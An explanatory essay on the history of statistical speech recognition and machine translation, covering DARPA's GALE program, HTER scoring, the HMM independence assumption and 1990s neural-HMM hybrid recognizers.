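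The two studies by Turchi's group describe the effect of more data differently, depending on the scale of their charts. The 2008 charts plotted scores against the number of sentences on a linear scale, so the curve flattened out, and Turchi and colleagues wrote of a "performance wall". The 2012 charts used a logarithmic scale, and the group reported no sign of shrinking gains. In both studies, phrase-based systems improved more and more slowly for each added sentence.

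The amount of transcribed telephone speech grew unevenly. Switchboard had supplied about 260 hours by 1993, and Cambridge's full training set in 2000 was only five hours larger. Laboratories could learn to make better use of those recordings, but almost none of the improvement in those seven years can have come from new ones. With the addition of the Fisher calls, Cambridge had 2,200 hours by 2004, a little over three doublings in four years.

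To repeat that growth, the field would have needed about 18,000 hours of transcribed calls. A laboratory that added 500 hours a year would have taken 4.4 years to double its data and another 8.8 years to double it again. If each doubling lowered WER by roughly 0.65 to 0.8 points, WER would have fallen by less than 0.2 points a year during the first doubling and by less than 0.1 points a year after that.

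## What did heavy government investment achieve?

In 2005 DARPA launched GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), which paid three groups of leading laboratories to transcribe and translate Arabic and Chinese. It gave them new data, tested them regularly and set a final target of 95% accuracy. The program, which cost up to $249 million, is therefore a good test of what money, data and competition could get out of the statistical methods. The gains were large in Arabic and smaller in Chinese.

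### Three teams and a final target of 95%

DARPA wanted software that could follow foreign news almost as it appeared, translate it into English and answer an analyst's questions about it. It hired IBM, BBN and SRI International, a nonprofit research organization in California. The three rushed to sign up top university laboratories as subcontractors, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*. BBN's team, AGILE, came to include Cambridge, LIMSI, Edinburgh, MIT and the University of Southern California. Each year DARPA could drop the weakest team, which BBN's team leader, John Makhoul, called "unthinkable" for his own team, or cancel the whole program.

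Olive, the DARPA manager in charge, put the accuracy of existing systems at 55% for translation from text and 35% for translation from speech. The first-year targets were 75% and 65%. *Rosetta*, a set of slides about the IBM team's work (Roukos, 2006), gives the fifth-year target as 95% for both. Reaching it meant eliminating eight of every nine errors that existing systems made on text and twelve of every thirteen on speech. *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*, an Associated Press report on the first year (Bergstein, 2006), pointed out that human translators might not be 95% accurate either.

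Olive didn't expect to reach the goal by adding data alone. Hand-written rules gave good translations but took a lot of labor, so the plan was to combine them with statistics and add parsing, word structure and name recognition. Olive also wanted each program to pass on several possible answers with their probabilities, so that the translation program could help choose between the speech recognizer's possible transcripts.

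### Counting an editor's corrections

GALE measured accuracy with HTER, short for human-targeted translation error rate. Language Log's *HTER* (2008), a post on a linguistics blog, explains the procedure. An editor who needs to know only English compares the machine's output with a reference translation, then makes as few changes as possible until the output has the same meaning in understandable English. A program counts the changes:

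$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Punctuation marks count as words, and moving a string of words any distance counts as one shift. Accuracy is 100% minus HTER.

In Language Log's example, the reference describes the arrest of three employees of a haulage firm over some chemical waste that nobody has yet identified. The machine garbled the last part into "a freight industry is still not clear what is the waste". The editor needed 2 deletions, 6 insertions and 2 shifts to repair the passage. The reference has 32 words and two full stops, so HTER is 10/34 = 29.4% and accuracy is 70.6%. The corrected version still has "officers of a freight industry" where the reference has employees of a haulage firm, so HTER can leave differences in meaning, as well as wording, uncounted.

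HTER also depends heavily on how hard the editors try. According to Roukos, several editors worked on each passage in the first evaluation, reviewers improved the results, and the final score used the lowest error rate for each passage. On IBM's newswire output, the rate was 21.2% after the first round of editing, 19.8% after the second and 16.5% in the final score. IBM also had its own staff edit 18 Arabic articles that LDC's editors had already corrected. LDC's editors found error rates of 19% to 21% for the three teams, or about 80% accuracy, while IBM's found 33% to 34% on the same translations, or about 67% accuracy.

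In the first year, DARPA judged teams on average accuracy. From the second year, 90% of the translated material had to reach the target, so a team could no longer make up for bad translations with good ones. Suppose a team translates seven articles with 90% accuracy and three of the same length with 70%. Its average is 84%, above a target of 80%, but it fails because only 70% of the material reaches the target.

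Roukos's figures allow a rough estimate of how much harder this made the test. Predictions of an article's HTER from its automatic scores were typically off by five or six points, so accuracy must have varied between articles by at least that much. If accuracy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, a team would have needed to average about 87% for nine in ten articles to reach 80%.

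Since HTER required human editors, the teams still tuned their systems to automatic scores such as BLEU. *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010), the BBN team's report on its third year, describes translations that often left words out. BBN found that tuning to NIST's version of BLEU produced shorter translations than tuning to IBM's, which has a slightly different brevity penalty. Switching to IBM's version improved HTER slightly.

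### The budget

DARPA's spending on GALE appears in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007 and 2008) and in DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010).

| Fiscal year | GALE budget | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | up to $42.9 million | Includes MADCAT, a program for reading scanned documents |
| 2007 | $50.7 million | |
| 2008 | $48.9 million | Figure from partway through the year |
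| 2009 | $46.4 million | Actual |
| 2010 | $37.4 million | Estimate |
| 2011 | $22.9 million | Estimate |

Funding from 2007 to 2011 totaled $206 million, and including 2006 brings the total to at most $249 million. The money also paid for the program's question-answering work and for moving the software into military use, so research on recognition and translation cost less than the total.

BBN's awards are consistent with these totals. It received $16 million for the second year (Speech Technology's *DARPA Awards BBN Technologies $16 Million in Defense Funding*). For the third year, it received $13 million for Arabic and $5 million for Mandarin (Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*). Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing* reports $17 million for the fifth year and $14 million for the fourth, apparently also for BBN. These awards total $65 million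 over four years, about a third of GALE's budget for 2007 to 2010.

### Which targets did the teams meet?

The first evaluation, in June 2006, covered newswire, informal web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation such as talk shows. Bergstein reports BBN's average scores:

| | Target | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| From text | 75% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| From speech | 65% | 69.4% | 67.1% |

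IBM did better on Arabic text and SRI did better in Mandarin. DARPA decided that all three teams had made enough progress to continue.

The Department of Defense reported in 2007 that GALE had cut translation errors "by a factor of 2" in its first year. BBN's scores are roughly consistent with that if the starting accuracy was 55% for text and 35% for speech. But those starting figures were DARPA's estimates, and it is unclear what kind of editing they assumed. IBM's editors found about 65% more errors than LDC's. If the 55% estimate assumed editing like IBM's, LDC's more thorough method alone would have lowered the measured error rate from 45% to about 27%, and nearly all the improvement on text would come from the change in measurement. There is some reason to suspect this, because IBM's new translation model that year, which used 3.4 million features of words and their contexts, scored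 only 0.9 BLEU points higher than its predecessor on NIST's 2005 test and 1.7 higher on the 2006 test. Still, IBM's figures cover only one component, and new training data could have helped separately.

Translation from Chinese fell behind in the second phase. It missed its newswire target of 75%, which was lower than the 80% set for Arabic, in the June 2007 evaluation and again in a retest that December. At a GALE meeting in April 2008, Philip Resnik chaired a panel titled "What the @#$% Do We Do About Chinese-English MT?" The Chinese newswire target was no higher than the first-year average for text, which BBN had just met, so missing it probably had more to do with the 90% rule than with any decline.

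In the third phase, BBN's team passed all four Arabic tests but only one of the four Chinese tests, the one on web text. Makhoul says it came close on the others. BBN's team had the best results of the three teams in both languages, so IBM and SRI probably did no better in Chinese. The extra $5 million for Mandarin had not been enough to close the gap.

BBN concluded from its errors that Chinese was significantly harder than Arabic to translate into English, and human translators also made more mistakes from Chinese. One difficulty is that Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so a program must decide where each word ends before looking it up. Names cause similar trouble. Language Log reports that Google's translator turned the airport name Shuangliu into "Double", the meaning of its first character, but got it right when the quotation marks around the name were removed.

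Most of the difficulty with Chinese clearly came after speech recognition, so recognition errors were not the main reason for the gap between the languages. In IBM's 2006 results on broadcast news, the Arabic recognizer got 24.4% of words wrong, and the final English translation had an HTER of 29.2%. The Mandarin recognizer got only 13.4% of characters wrong, though character and word errors aren't directly comparable, and the translation had a higher HTER of 32.4%.

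Public results for the last two phases are scarce. The program's reference book, *Handbook of Natural Language Processing and Machine Translation* (Olive, Christianson and McCary), describes the work as of the end of the third year. In February 2010, DARPA still listed 95% accuracy as a goal for fiscal 2011, while BBN hoped to reach 90% by the end of the final year.

Judging by the only figure from the end of the program, GALE reached about 90% accuracy. Boland's *Fighting Words*, an article based on interviews with DARPA's Bonnie Dorr, reports that error rates for translating unstructured Arabic audio fell from 35% to 10%, with similar numbers for Chinese. The 35% can't be the program's starting point for speech, which was 35% accuracy, or a 65% error rate. It is close to IBM's HTER of 35.6% on Arabic broadcast conversation in 2006. If that was the baseline, GALE removed about 70% of the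 remaining errors in four or five years, an impressive result but still short of the target.

Boland doesn't name the test or the system, so the 10% figure should be treated with some caution. In the third phase, BBN's Arabic recognizer still got 12.3% of words wrong on broadcast conversation, before any translation. The statement about Chinese is harder to accept, because BBN's Chinese score on NIST's fixed progress test rose by only 2.3 BLEU points between 2008 and 2012.

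The software was useful long before it was 90% accurate. In *Soldiers Search Syntax*, Robinson credits GALE with helping US Central Command filter about 5,000 Arabic articles a week down to 300 worth sending to human translators. But Olive's slides give the same numbers for May 2005, when GALE had barely begun. Systems that DARPA rated at 55% accuracy were apparently good enough to find the articles worth translating.

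### Arabic and Mandarin speech recognition

GALE's clearest successes were in speech recognition, because teams could test old and new recognizers on the same recordings. The IBM results below come from Roukos, the results for BBN's team up to 2007 from Nguyen, Lamel and Woodland's *AGILE's Progress in Speech to Text*, and the last two rows from Makhoul. Mandarin figures count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

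| Recognizer | Period | Test | Error rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, both languages | December 2005 to June 2006 | RT-04 | 22–23% to about 13% | 42% |
| BBN team, Arabic | 2006 to 2007 | GALE 2006 | 23.8% to 17.0% | 29% |
| BBN team, Arabic | 2006 to 2007 | GALE 2007 | 16.0% to 11.8% | 26% |
| BBN team, Mandarin | June 2006 to December 2007 | GALE 2006 | 16.6% to 14.4% | 13% |
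| BBN team, Mandarin | June 2006 to December 2007 | GALE 2007 | 11.4% to 8.5% | 25% |
| BBN alone, Arabic | Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 2008 development set | 13.0% to 10.8% | 17% |
| BBN alone, Mandarin | Phase 2.5 to Phase 3.5 | GALE 2008 | 12.3% to 11.7% | 5% |

IBM's 42% drop in six months is less impressive than it looks. In the 2006 evaluation, its Arabic recognizer had an error rate of 24.4% on broadcast news, compared with 13.7% on IBM's own development recordings. It did especially badly on programs from LBC, a broadcaster that barely featured in its training data. Roukos concluded that IBM needed at least ten hours of speech from each source.

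More data was one major cause of the improvement. BBN's Mandarin training speech grew from 520 hours in June 2006 to 1,370 in the first year, and to 1,567 by the end of 2007. In that first year, the error rate fell from 19.0% to 17.2% on the 2006 test and from 14.0% to 11.6% on a development set. That is 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points per doubling of the data, though BBN may have made other changes to its acoustic models that year.

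For IBM's Arabic recognizer, data mattered less than better modelling of the language. Roukos lists five improvements that together gained 7.0 points. New transcripts from LDC contributed 1.2 points, and training on speech without human transcripts contributed 1.3. A larger vocabulary added 1.5 points, and letting two versions of the recognizer adapt to each other's output added 1.0. The largest gain, 2.0 points, came from adding the short vowels that Arabic writing normally leaves out to the pronunciation dictionary.

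Arabic also has an enormous number of word forms, 60 billion by one estimate, because short words such as "and", "with" and "the" attach to the word that follows. BBN built a recognizer that worked with 65,000 word parts (morphemes) instead of 350,000 whole words. On its own it was no better than BBN's other recognizers, but it made different mistakes. On the 2007 test, the three BBN recognizers had error rates of 14.0%, 14.4% and 14.6%, and merging their outputs lowered the rate to 12.9%. Adding output from Cambridge and LIMSI lowered it to 11.8%.

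LIMSI's experiments with splitting words into parts showed that a gain from linguistic knowledge could disappear as data grew. With a language model trained on 100 million words, its best splitting method lowered the error rate from 22.0% to 21.6%. With 1.1 billion words and full training, splitting no longer helped on its own, although combining the outputs of the split-word and whole-word systems still lowered the error rate by about 0.6 points. All three laboratories in BBN's team kept hidden Markov models at the core of their recognizers, even when Cambridge and LIMSI added features computed by small neural networks.

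Some of the later progress came from utterance boundaries that people had marked by hand, which BBN's recognizers could use in the third phase. These boundaries alone cut errors by about 6% in Arabic and 5% in Mandarin. BBN's overall reduction in Mandarin was only 5–9%, so its recognizer had otherwise improved little. The other laboratories reduced their Mandarin errors more, Cambridge by about 9% and LIMSI by over 15%, though hand-marked boundaries may account for part of those gains too.

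### Does GALE count against a general stall?

These results show that statistical speech recognition was still improving on at least some tasks after 2004. Between 2006 and 2007, BBN's team cut its Arabic errors by more than a quarter in about a year, faster than the field's usual pace in English under EARS.

But Arabic and Mandarin had more room to improve. In 2006, BBN trained its Mandarin system on only about a quarter as much speech as Cambridge had used for English calls two years earlier. Part of GALE's progress therefore came from catching up with the data and methods that English recognizers already had. Gains also shrank as the program went on, to between 12% and 20% for Arabic at the three laboratories in the third phase. These results are compatible with a plateau in English conversation, where the easy gains had already been made.

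Conversation also remained difficult in GALE. In the 2008 test, BBN's Mandarin recognizer got 4.6% of characters wrong on broadcast news and 18.7% wrong on broadcast conversation.

In translation, the teams advanced through many small improvements. Makhoul's report lists these gains at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute alone:

| Change | Gain in BLEU points |
|---|---|
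| Tuning method that could handle tens of thousands of weights | 1.1 to 1.5 (Chinese) |
| Choosing the translation with the highest expected BLEU score | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Word-alignment program built on linguistic knowledge | 0.7 (Arabic) |
| Penalty for moving very long phrases | 0.4 |
| Finer grammatical categories | 0.3 (Chinese) |
| Better handling of ambiguous Arabic word forms | 0.3 |
| Separate language models for different kinds of text | 0.2 (Chinese) |
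| Correcting spelling in the Arabic source | 0.1 |

These gains come from different systems, so they can't be added together. The team also measured them on data it had used for tuning, so they may have been smaller on new text. Olive's plan to combine rules with statistics produced one of the larger gains. BBN ran Arabic text through a rule-based translator from the company Sakhr, then had its own statistical system correct the English. Adding this combination to the team's other systems raised BLEU by more than a point on newswire and web text, even though both systems were already contributing separately.

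GALE kept statistical translation improving, but BBN's team alone needed seven organizations to work on translation, and by the third phase most individual changes gained less than a point. DARPA's budget doesn't separate translation from the rest of the program, so no one can reliably estimate what each point cost. DARPA ended GALE before it reached 95% on news and moved on to BOLT (Broad Operational Language Translation), which took on informal conversation, email and messaging, and later paid for some early work on neural translation.

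## What limited the statistical models?

In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) wrote that the gains from more data and discriminative training, the usual ways of improving speech recognizers, "may well have run their course". Both worked at Nuance, the dictation company, and suspected that the limit came from an assumption built into every HMM recognizer. Phrase-based translation was similarly limited by what its models could represent.

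### The independence assumption

Because an HMM treats each frame of sound as independent of the others once its state is known, the probability of a recording $x$ and a path of states $s$ is a plain product:

$$p(x, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} a(s_t, s_{t+1})\ \prod_{t=1}^{n} b_{s_t}(x_t)$$

Here $a$ is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and $b$ is the frame's score under the state's bell curves.

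Suppose a speaker holds a vowel for ten frames, and each frame fits "oh" twice as well as "ah". The model multiplies the ten ratios and favors "oh" by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. But the ten frames are nearly the same sound, so the real evidence may be little better than 2 to 1. According to Wegmann and Gillick, the large weight that recognizers put on the language model corrects for this kind of overcounting.

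Speech researchers knew that the assumption was false. To measure how many errors it caused, Wegmann and Gillick created artificial test speech for which it was true. They chose an easy task, recognizing sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and a deliberately simple recognizer with one bell curve per state. On about an hour of real speech from 18 people, the recognizer's WER was 18%.

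The researchers first matched every frame of the real recordings to a state, then pooled all the frames that belonged to the same state. They made artificial recordings by replacing each frame of a real one with a random draw from the pool for its state. This removed only the connection between one frame and the next. The words, length and sequence of states stayed the same, and every frame was still real speech. They also generated some speech entirely from the model, and made hybrids that kept part of each original recording.

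| Test speech | WER |
|---|---|
| Generated from the recognizer's own model | 0.2% |
| Generated from curves with heavier tails than the recognizer assumes | 0.4% |
| Real frames, each drawn at random from its state's pool | 0.6% |
| The same, with the first frame of each stretch in one state put back | 5.7% |
| Original recordings | 17.7% |

A separate check confirmed that the bell curves fit real speech badly, but the poor fit added less than half a point to the error rate. Nearly all the errors appeared when the frames were put back in their natural order. A stretch in one state lasts 3.4 frames on average, so restoring only the first frame of each stretch changed less than a third of the recording, but errors still rose more than ninefold.

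In another comparison, each extra frame of real speech added little. When every stretch repeated its first frame, WER was 23.8% for real frames and 4.4% for random draws. Restoring the remaining frames lowered WER by only a quarter for real frames, to 17.7%, but by 86% for random draws.

### Longer stretches of real speech

Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011), in *Don't multiply lightly*, began with fully simulated speech and replaced one component at a time with its real counterpart, such as the time a speaker spends in each state. Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues, in *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR*, then applied the method to recordings of meetings. They drew whole stretches of speech from the pools instead of single frames, which preserved the natural connections within each stretch but not between stretches.

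| Piece drawn at random | WER, close microphones | WER, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Stretch in one state | 9.6% | 23.2% |
| Phone | 21.4% | 45.5% |
| Word | 37.6% | 63.5% |
| None (original recordings) | 44.7% | 71.4% |

Parthasarathi and colleagues stress the first step, where errors on the close microphones grew fivefold, and report that the pattern matches earlier results on the Wall Street Journal and Switchboard corpora. But the step from phones to words added the most errors in percentage points. About four-fifths of the added errors appeared only once the pieces were longer than a single state, so a model would have had to look well beyond neighboring frames to avoid them.

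A separate weakness was that the sound vectors changed too much with the microphone and the room. A recognizer trained on close microphones got 43.0% of words wrong on speech simulated from the distant-microphone model, even though that speech fit the independence assumption perfectly. Adapting the recognizer lowered the error rate to 15.4%, still 11 times its 1.4% rate on simulated close-microphone speech.

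### Why discriminative training worked

Wegmann and Gillick came to the subject by accident. They had trained a recognizer on simulated speech, tested it on more simulated speech, and got a word error rate (WER) of 2.0%. Discriminative training then lowered the WER to 0.7%, which should have been impossible because the model already matched the data exactly. The improvement was possible because they had, out of habit, left the language-model weight at 16, their usual setting for real speech. With the correct weight of 1, the WER was 0.2% and discriminative training made no difference.

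So the training had been correcting badly weighted scores by slightly shifting thousands of bell curves. On the real recordings, where overcounting is unavoidable, it cut errors from 18% to 12%. The title of Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012) states the conclusion: *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*. If that is right, one of the decade's most useful techniques worked by indirectly compensating for the HMM's central flaw.

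### How far the diagnosis goes

Even a perfect model should not be expected to reach 0.6% on real speech, because independent frames carry more information than real ones. Similarly, a listener learns more from hearing ten people each say a word once than from hearing one person say it ten times. A questioner made that point after a conference talk in 2013, according to a transcript from SuperLectures, a site for recorded lectures. Another objected that the experiment changes the problem to suit the model. Wegmann agreed that nobody could expect such low rates on real speech. When Wegmann and Gillick drew frames only from the same speaker, WER rose to 2.0%, though their pools were then so small that the frames were no longer fully independent.

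A stronger reason for caution is that, in their own paper, the error rate fell by two-thirds while the independence assumption stayed in place. Using ten bell curves per state instead of one lowered WER on the real recordings from 18% to 12%, and larger, more refined models brought it below 6%. Wegmann and Gillick believed that most of the remaining errors came from the assumption and that a single HMM trained in the standard way could hardly do better, but they did not test this.

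The 2013 talk presented Project OUCH, short for "Outing Unfortunate Characteristics of HMMs". The project continued this work at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, and Nelson Morgan was one of its senior researchers. In *Ouch*, Cohen and Wegmann (2013) called HMM-based recognition "maddeningly brittle". The project's researchers also interviewed about 85 people in the speech and language industry, mostly researchers and developers. The interviewees most often blamed the handling of natural language and the acoustic model, followed by poor robustness. They had tried almost everything to fix their systems, and many had found that correcting the pronunciation dictionary was a waste of time.

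The interviewers started with people they knew and asked each one whom to call next. They also hoped the answers would help persuade the government to fund more research. The survey is therefore decent evidence that dissatisfaction was common among practitioners, but weak evidence about which part of the systems was most at fault.

### How IBM reached 15.2%

Lacking a replacement for the HMM, laboratories stacked corrections on top of it. The telephone recognizer that IBM entered in the 2004 evaluation, which Soltau and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe, shows how much this could achieve. These are its error rates on the RT-04 test after each stage:

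| Stage | WER | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| General model for all speakers | 26.7% | |
| Second model, normalized and adapted to the speaker | 18.8% | 30% |
| Third, larger model, adapted using the second one's transcript | 16.4% | 13% |
| Larger language model and a final choice among likely words | 15.2% | 7% |

The first transcript is full of mistakes but good enough to estimate the length of the speaker's vocal tract and adjust the sound vectors and bell curves to the voice. The second model then transcribes the call again, and the third, which has 849,000 bell curves, uses that better transcript to make its own adjustments. Finally, a language model with 100 million word sequences, about 25 times as many as the one used before, rescores the most likely sentences.

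Each stage combines several techniques, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one. Chen and colleagues measured some of them separately on the RT-03 test. With everything else in the third model fixed, discriminative training of both the bell curves and the sound vectors lowered WER from 22.1% to 19.2%, a relative reduction of 13%. Adapting the third model with another model's transcript instead of its own lowered WER by only 0.4 points. In the second model, adjusting the centres of the bell curves to each speaker lowered WER by about one point.

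Some of the corrections worked around the independence assumption without removing it. For example, IBM computed each sound vector from nine neighboring frames, so a vector carried some context even though the model still treated it as independent of the next.

### One German verb

The German sentence "Er schlägt dem Ausschuss einen neuen Termin vor" ("He proposes a new date to the committee") illustrates the trouble in translation. Its verb is "vorschlagen" (to propose), which splits in two here, with "schlägt" second and "vor" last. On its own, "schlägt" usually means "hits" or "beats".

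"Proposes" links to both "schlägt" and "vor", so any phrase-table entry for it must also include every word between them, seven German words in all. The entry helps only when the same seven words appear again. With 100 possible recipients and 100 things to propose, the table would need 10,000 entries for this one pattern. Most would never occur in the training text, and probabilities based on one or two occurrences are unreliable.

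Without such an entry, the program translates "schlägt" by itself. The translation model uses only the current phrase, so it can't account for the "vor" six words later. The language model uses only the last few English words, and "he beats the committee" is good English. The output might well be "he beats the committee a new date before".

Word order causes a different problem if the sentence follows "weil" ("because"). The verb is then whole again but stands at the end, as in "weil er dem Ausschuss einen neuen Termin vorschlägt". To produce "because he proposes a new date to the committee", the program must jump forward five words to the verb, back four to the new date and back five to the committee. The basic distance penalty for these jumps is 14, while the garbled "because he the committee a new date proposes" has no penalty. Adding "für die nächste Sitzung" ("for the next meeting")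 after "Termin" raises the penalty to 26 if the object stays in one piece. Developers usually capped the length of jumps to keep the search fast, and a cap of six words would rule out the correct translation of the longer sentence.

Developers also built the phrase table, the language model and the reordering model separately, and tuning only set the balance between them. If the system translated "schlägt" as "beats", tuning could give the whole phrase table less weight, but it could not make the system account for a later "vor" that changes the verb's meaning. Finer tuning still produced one of the larger gains in GALE.

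Syntax-based systems could handle such verbs with a single rule. But judges only modestly preferred the English–German translations from Edinburgh's syntax-based system to those from its phrase-based system, so word order was only part of the problem even for German.

### Were data and computing the real shortage?

A system can make an error because its model scores a bad answer above a good one, or because the search discards a good answer too early. To tell which happened, a researcher can compare the model's score for the correct answer with its score for the system's output. If the correct answer scores higher, the search missed it. If it scores lower, the error comes from the model, and more computing for the search won't fix it.

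The Moses manual's "ein haus ist das" is a small example of a model error. The program found "this is a house" once the reordering penalty was switched off, so the phrase table contained the right phrases and the search could reach them, but the scoring had favored another translation. For a real-time version of IBM's 2004 speech recognizer, Chen and colleagues put search errors at 2.2% in the fast first pass and 0.3% in the second. Word error rates were 28.7% and 19.0%, so nearly all the mistakes came from the models.

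The remaining possibility is that the models were sound in principle but too small or trained on too little data. In theory, an HMM with enough states can represent connections between frames by using separate states for different histories. Larger models did keep reducing errors. IBM's slower recognizer, which took ten times the processing time of the live version, made 20% fewer errors (15.2% against 19.0%).

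More training data also reduced errors, but too slowly to close the gap with human listeners. In a direct comparison on RT-03, raising the training speech from 360 to 2,100 hours lowered WER from 30.2% to 25.9%, or about 14% fewer errors. If every further sixfold increase had removed the same share of errors, halving IBM's errors would have taken nearly 3,000 times as much data, or about 6 million hours of transcribed calls.

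Translation shows a similar division. In the experiment by Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini, testing Moses on sentences from its own training data closed only about half the gap between its score on new sentences and the score of the human reference. (The reference is a harsh standard, because a second human translation would also score below 15.)

The best argument for the old models was that the alternatives did worse. Bilmes (1999) added direct links between sound measurements to the HMM, choosing the links that mattered most in the training data. Others modelled whole phones as units, which avoids the independence assumption within each phone. At the 2013 talk, a questioner who had tried such models said that they always did worse than HMMs when used alone and added little when combined with them. Wegmann replied that nobody had measured why they failed, and that the field had also given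 up on neural networks twenty years earlier and later returned to them.

The neural recognizers that first replaced Gaussian mixtures kept the HMM. *On quantifying the quality of acoustic models in hybrid DNN-HMM ASR* states that the HMM in these hybrid recognizers still relies on the independence assumption. The assumption caused errors, but better scores for each state could still remove many of them.

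## Why did neural networks lose to Gaussian mixtures in the 1990s?

Speech researchers already had a neural alternative to Gaussian mixtures in the early 1990s, the hybrid recognizer developed by Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan. It keeps the HMM, the dictionary and the language model but uses a neural network to score the sound. Hybrids did respectably in government tests, but most laboratories stayed with Gaussian mixtures, which were more accurate once fully tuned and needed far fewer resources to develop.

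### From network outputs to HMM scores

An HMM needs to know how likely a state $q$ is to produce a sound $x$, written $p(x|q)$. A network that classifies sounds estimates the reverse, $p(q|x)$, the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\frac{p(x|q)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(q|x)}{p(q)}$$

The left side is the scaled likelihood. Its denominator, $p(x)$, is the same for every state at a given frame, so it doesn't affect which words the recognizer chooses. The $p(q)$ on the right side is the share of training frames that belong to state $q$.

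Suppose silence makes up 20% of the training frames and *th* only 1%. For one faint frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.40 and *th* a probability of 0.10. Dividing each probability by its class's share of the training frames gives scaled likelihoods of 0.40/0.20 = 2 for silence and 0.10/0.01 = 10 for *th*. The frame is therefore five times as likely under *th* as under silence, although the network gives silence four times the probability. Without the division, the recognizer would count the rarity of *th* twice, because the dictionary and the language model already reflect how often each phone occurs.

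*Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes two kinds of network that estimate the probability of each phone. The simpler one takes in nine frames, the current frame and four on either side, and passes them through a single hidden layer. Nine frames cover about 0.14 seconds of speech, so the network can learn how neighboring frames depend on each other, which an ordinary Gaussian mixture can't. But the HMM still multiplies the frame scores together as if they were independent, so it overcounts the evidence that neighboring frames share.

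The other kind is the recurrent network in ABBOT, which Tony Robinson and others built at Cambridge University. At each frame, it combines the new sound vector with 256 numbers carried over from the previous frame. From these it computes the phone probabilities and 256 new numbers for the next frame, so information can persist from the start of an utterance. The output lags four frames behind the sound, so the network can also use a little of the sound that follows each frame. The network had only about 80,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 2.5 million in the group's largest single-layer network.

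To train either kind of network, a program uses the current network to match the transcript to the recording and label every frame with a phone. It then trains the network on those labels and uses the improved network to label the frames again.

### How hybrids did in the government tests

*Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) describes ABBOT, a hybrid that took part in the November 1993 tests, in which recognizers transcribed sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley also entered a hybrid. Cambridge's engineering department fielded two teams, one with ABBOT and one with Gaussian mixtures.

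Gaussian systems had the lowest error rates. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues reported that baseline systems got between 11.7% and 19.0% of words wrong on the large-vocabulary test, where LIMSI's system did best. On a test with a 5,000-word vocabulary, the range was 8.7% to 17.7%, and Cambridge's Gaussian team did best.

In the 1995 test, speakers used various microphones that the teams did not know in advance. Kershaw, Robinson and Renals report in *The 1995 ABBOT LVCSR System for Multiple Unknown Microphones* that ABBOT's official error rates were 19.8% on those microphones and 12.5% on the standard headset. ABBOT had about a tenth as many parameters as a conventional recognizer.

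By 1998, Cambridge, ICSI and Sheffield had pooled their networks for the broadcast-news evaluation. Their joint system merged the outputs of five networks and had error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two parts of the test (Ellis, 1998, in *Broadcast News*). According to Robinson and colleagues, it made about 30% more errors than the best entries.

Hybrids seem to have done even worse on conversational speech. At a 1996 summer workshop on Switchboard, a team with a neural hybrid started at a word error rate of 64.9% and reduced it to 59%, according to ISIP. Three other teams started between 46% and 55%. The teams may have used different training or test calls, but the differences would have to be large to explain a gap of about ten points or more.

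### Why Gaussian systems were more accurate

Robinson and colleagues attributed much of their hybrid system's 1998 deficit to its lack of speaker adaptation. In slides from that September, Ellis (1998) put the usual reduction in errors from adaptation and normalization at 10–20%. If the hybrid made 130 errors for every 100 by the best system, a reduction of that size would have left it with 104 to 117, closing 43–87% of the gap.

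Adaptation suited Gaussian mixtures because every bell curve has a centre. The usual method, maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), moves many centres at once with a single formula:

$$\mu' = A\mu + b$$

Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) adapts a Gaussian mixture system to a new speaker by moving each Gaussian's centre $\mu$ to $A\mu + b$. Many Gaussians share the same $A$ and $b$, so a program can estimate them from a small amount of speech and apply them to phones the speaker has not yet said. A classifying network has no Gaussian centres, so MLLR doesn't work on it.

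But Kershaw and colleagues used a substitute, a small extra layer in front of ABBOT's network that transformed the sound vectors for each speaker. They took the recognizer's first transcript as correct, adjusted only the new layer to fit it, transcribed the speech again and repeated the process. Three rounds removed 18.2% of errors with the unfamiliar microphones and 10.7% with the headset. Hybrids could therefore adapt to a speaker in 1995. The absence of adaptation in 1998 was partly a choice, as Robinson and colleagues wrote that they had focused on other areas.

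Context-dependent states also favored the Gaussian systems. A Gaussian recognizer had thousands of them, to account for each phone's neighbors, whereas the basic ABBOT system had 54 phone models with no context. Kershaw and colleagues extended it by splitting the probability into two factors:

$$p(\text{phone, context}\,|\,x) = p(\text{phone}\,|\,x)\; p(\text{context}\,|\,\text{phone}, x)$$

The main network supplied the first factor, and a small extra network for each phone supplied the second. If the main network gives *t* a probability of 0.5 and the extra network gives "*t* after *s*" a probability of 0.2, the combination gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Franco, Cohen and colleagues (1994) had used a similar factorization in *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation in a Hybrid HMM-Neural Net Speech Recognition System*. In ABBOT, 527 context-dependent phones reduced errors by 11–15%.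 WER fell from 24.6% to 21.9% on one set of recordings, from 14.4% to 12.3% on another and from 15.3% to 13.6% on a third.

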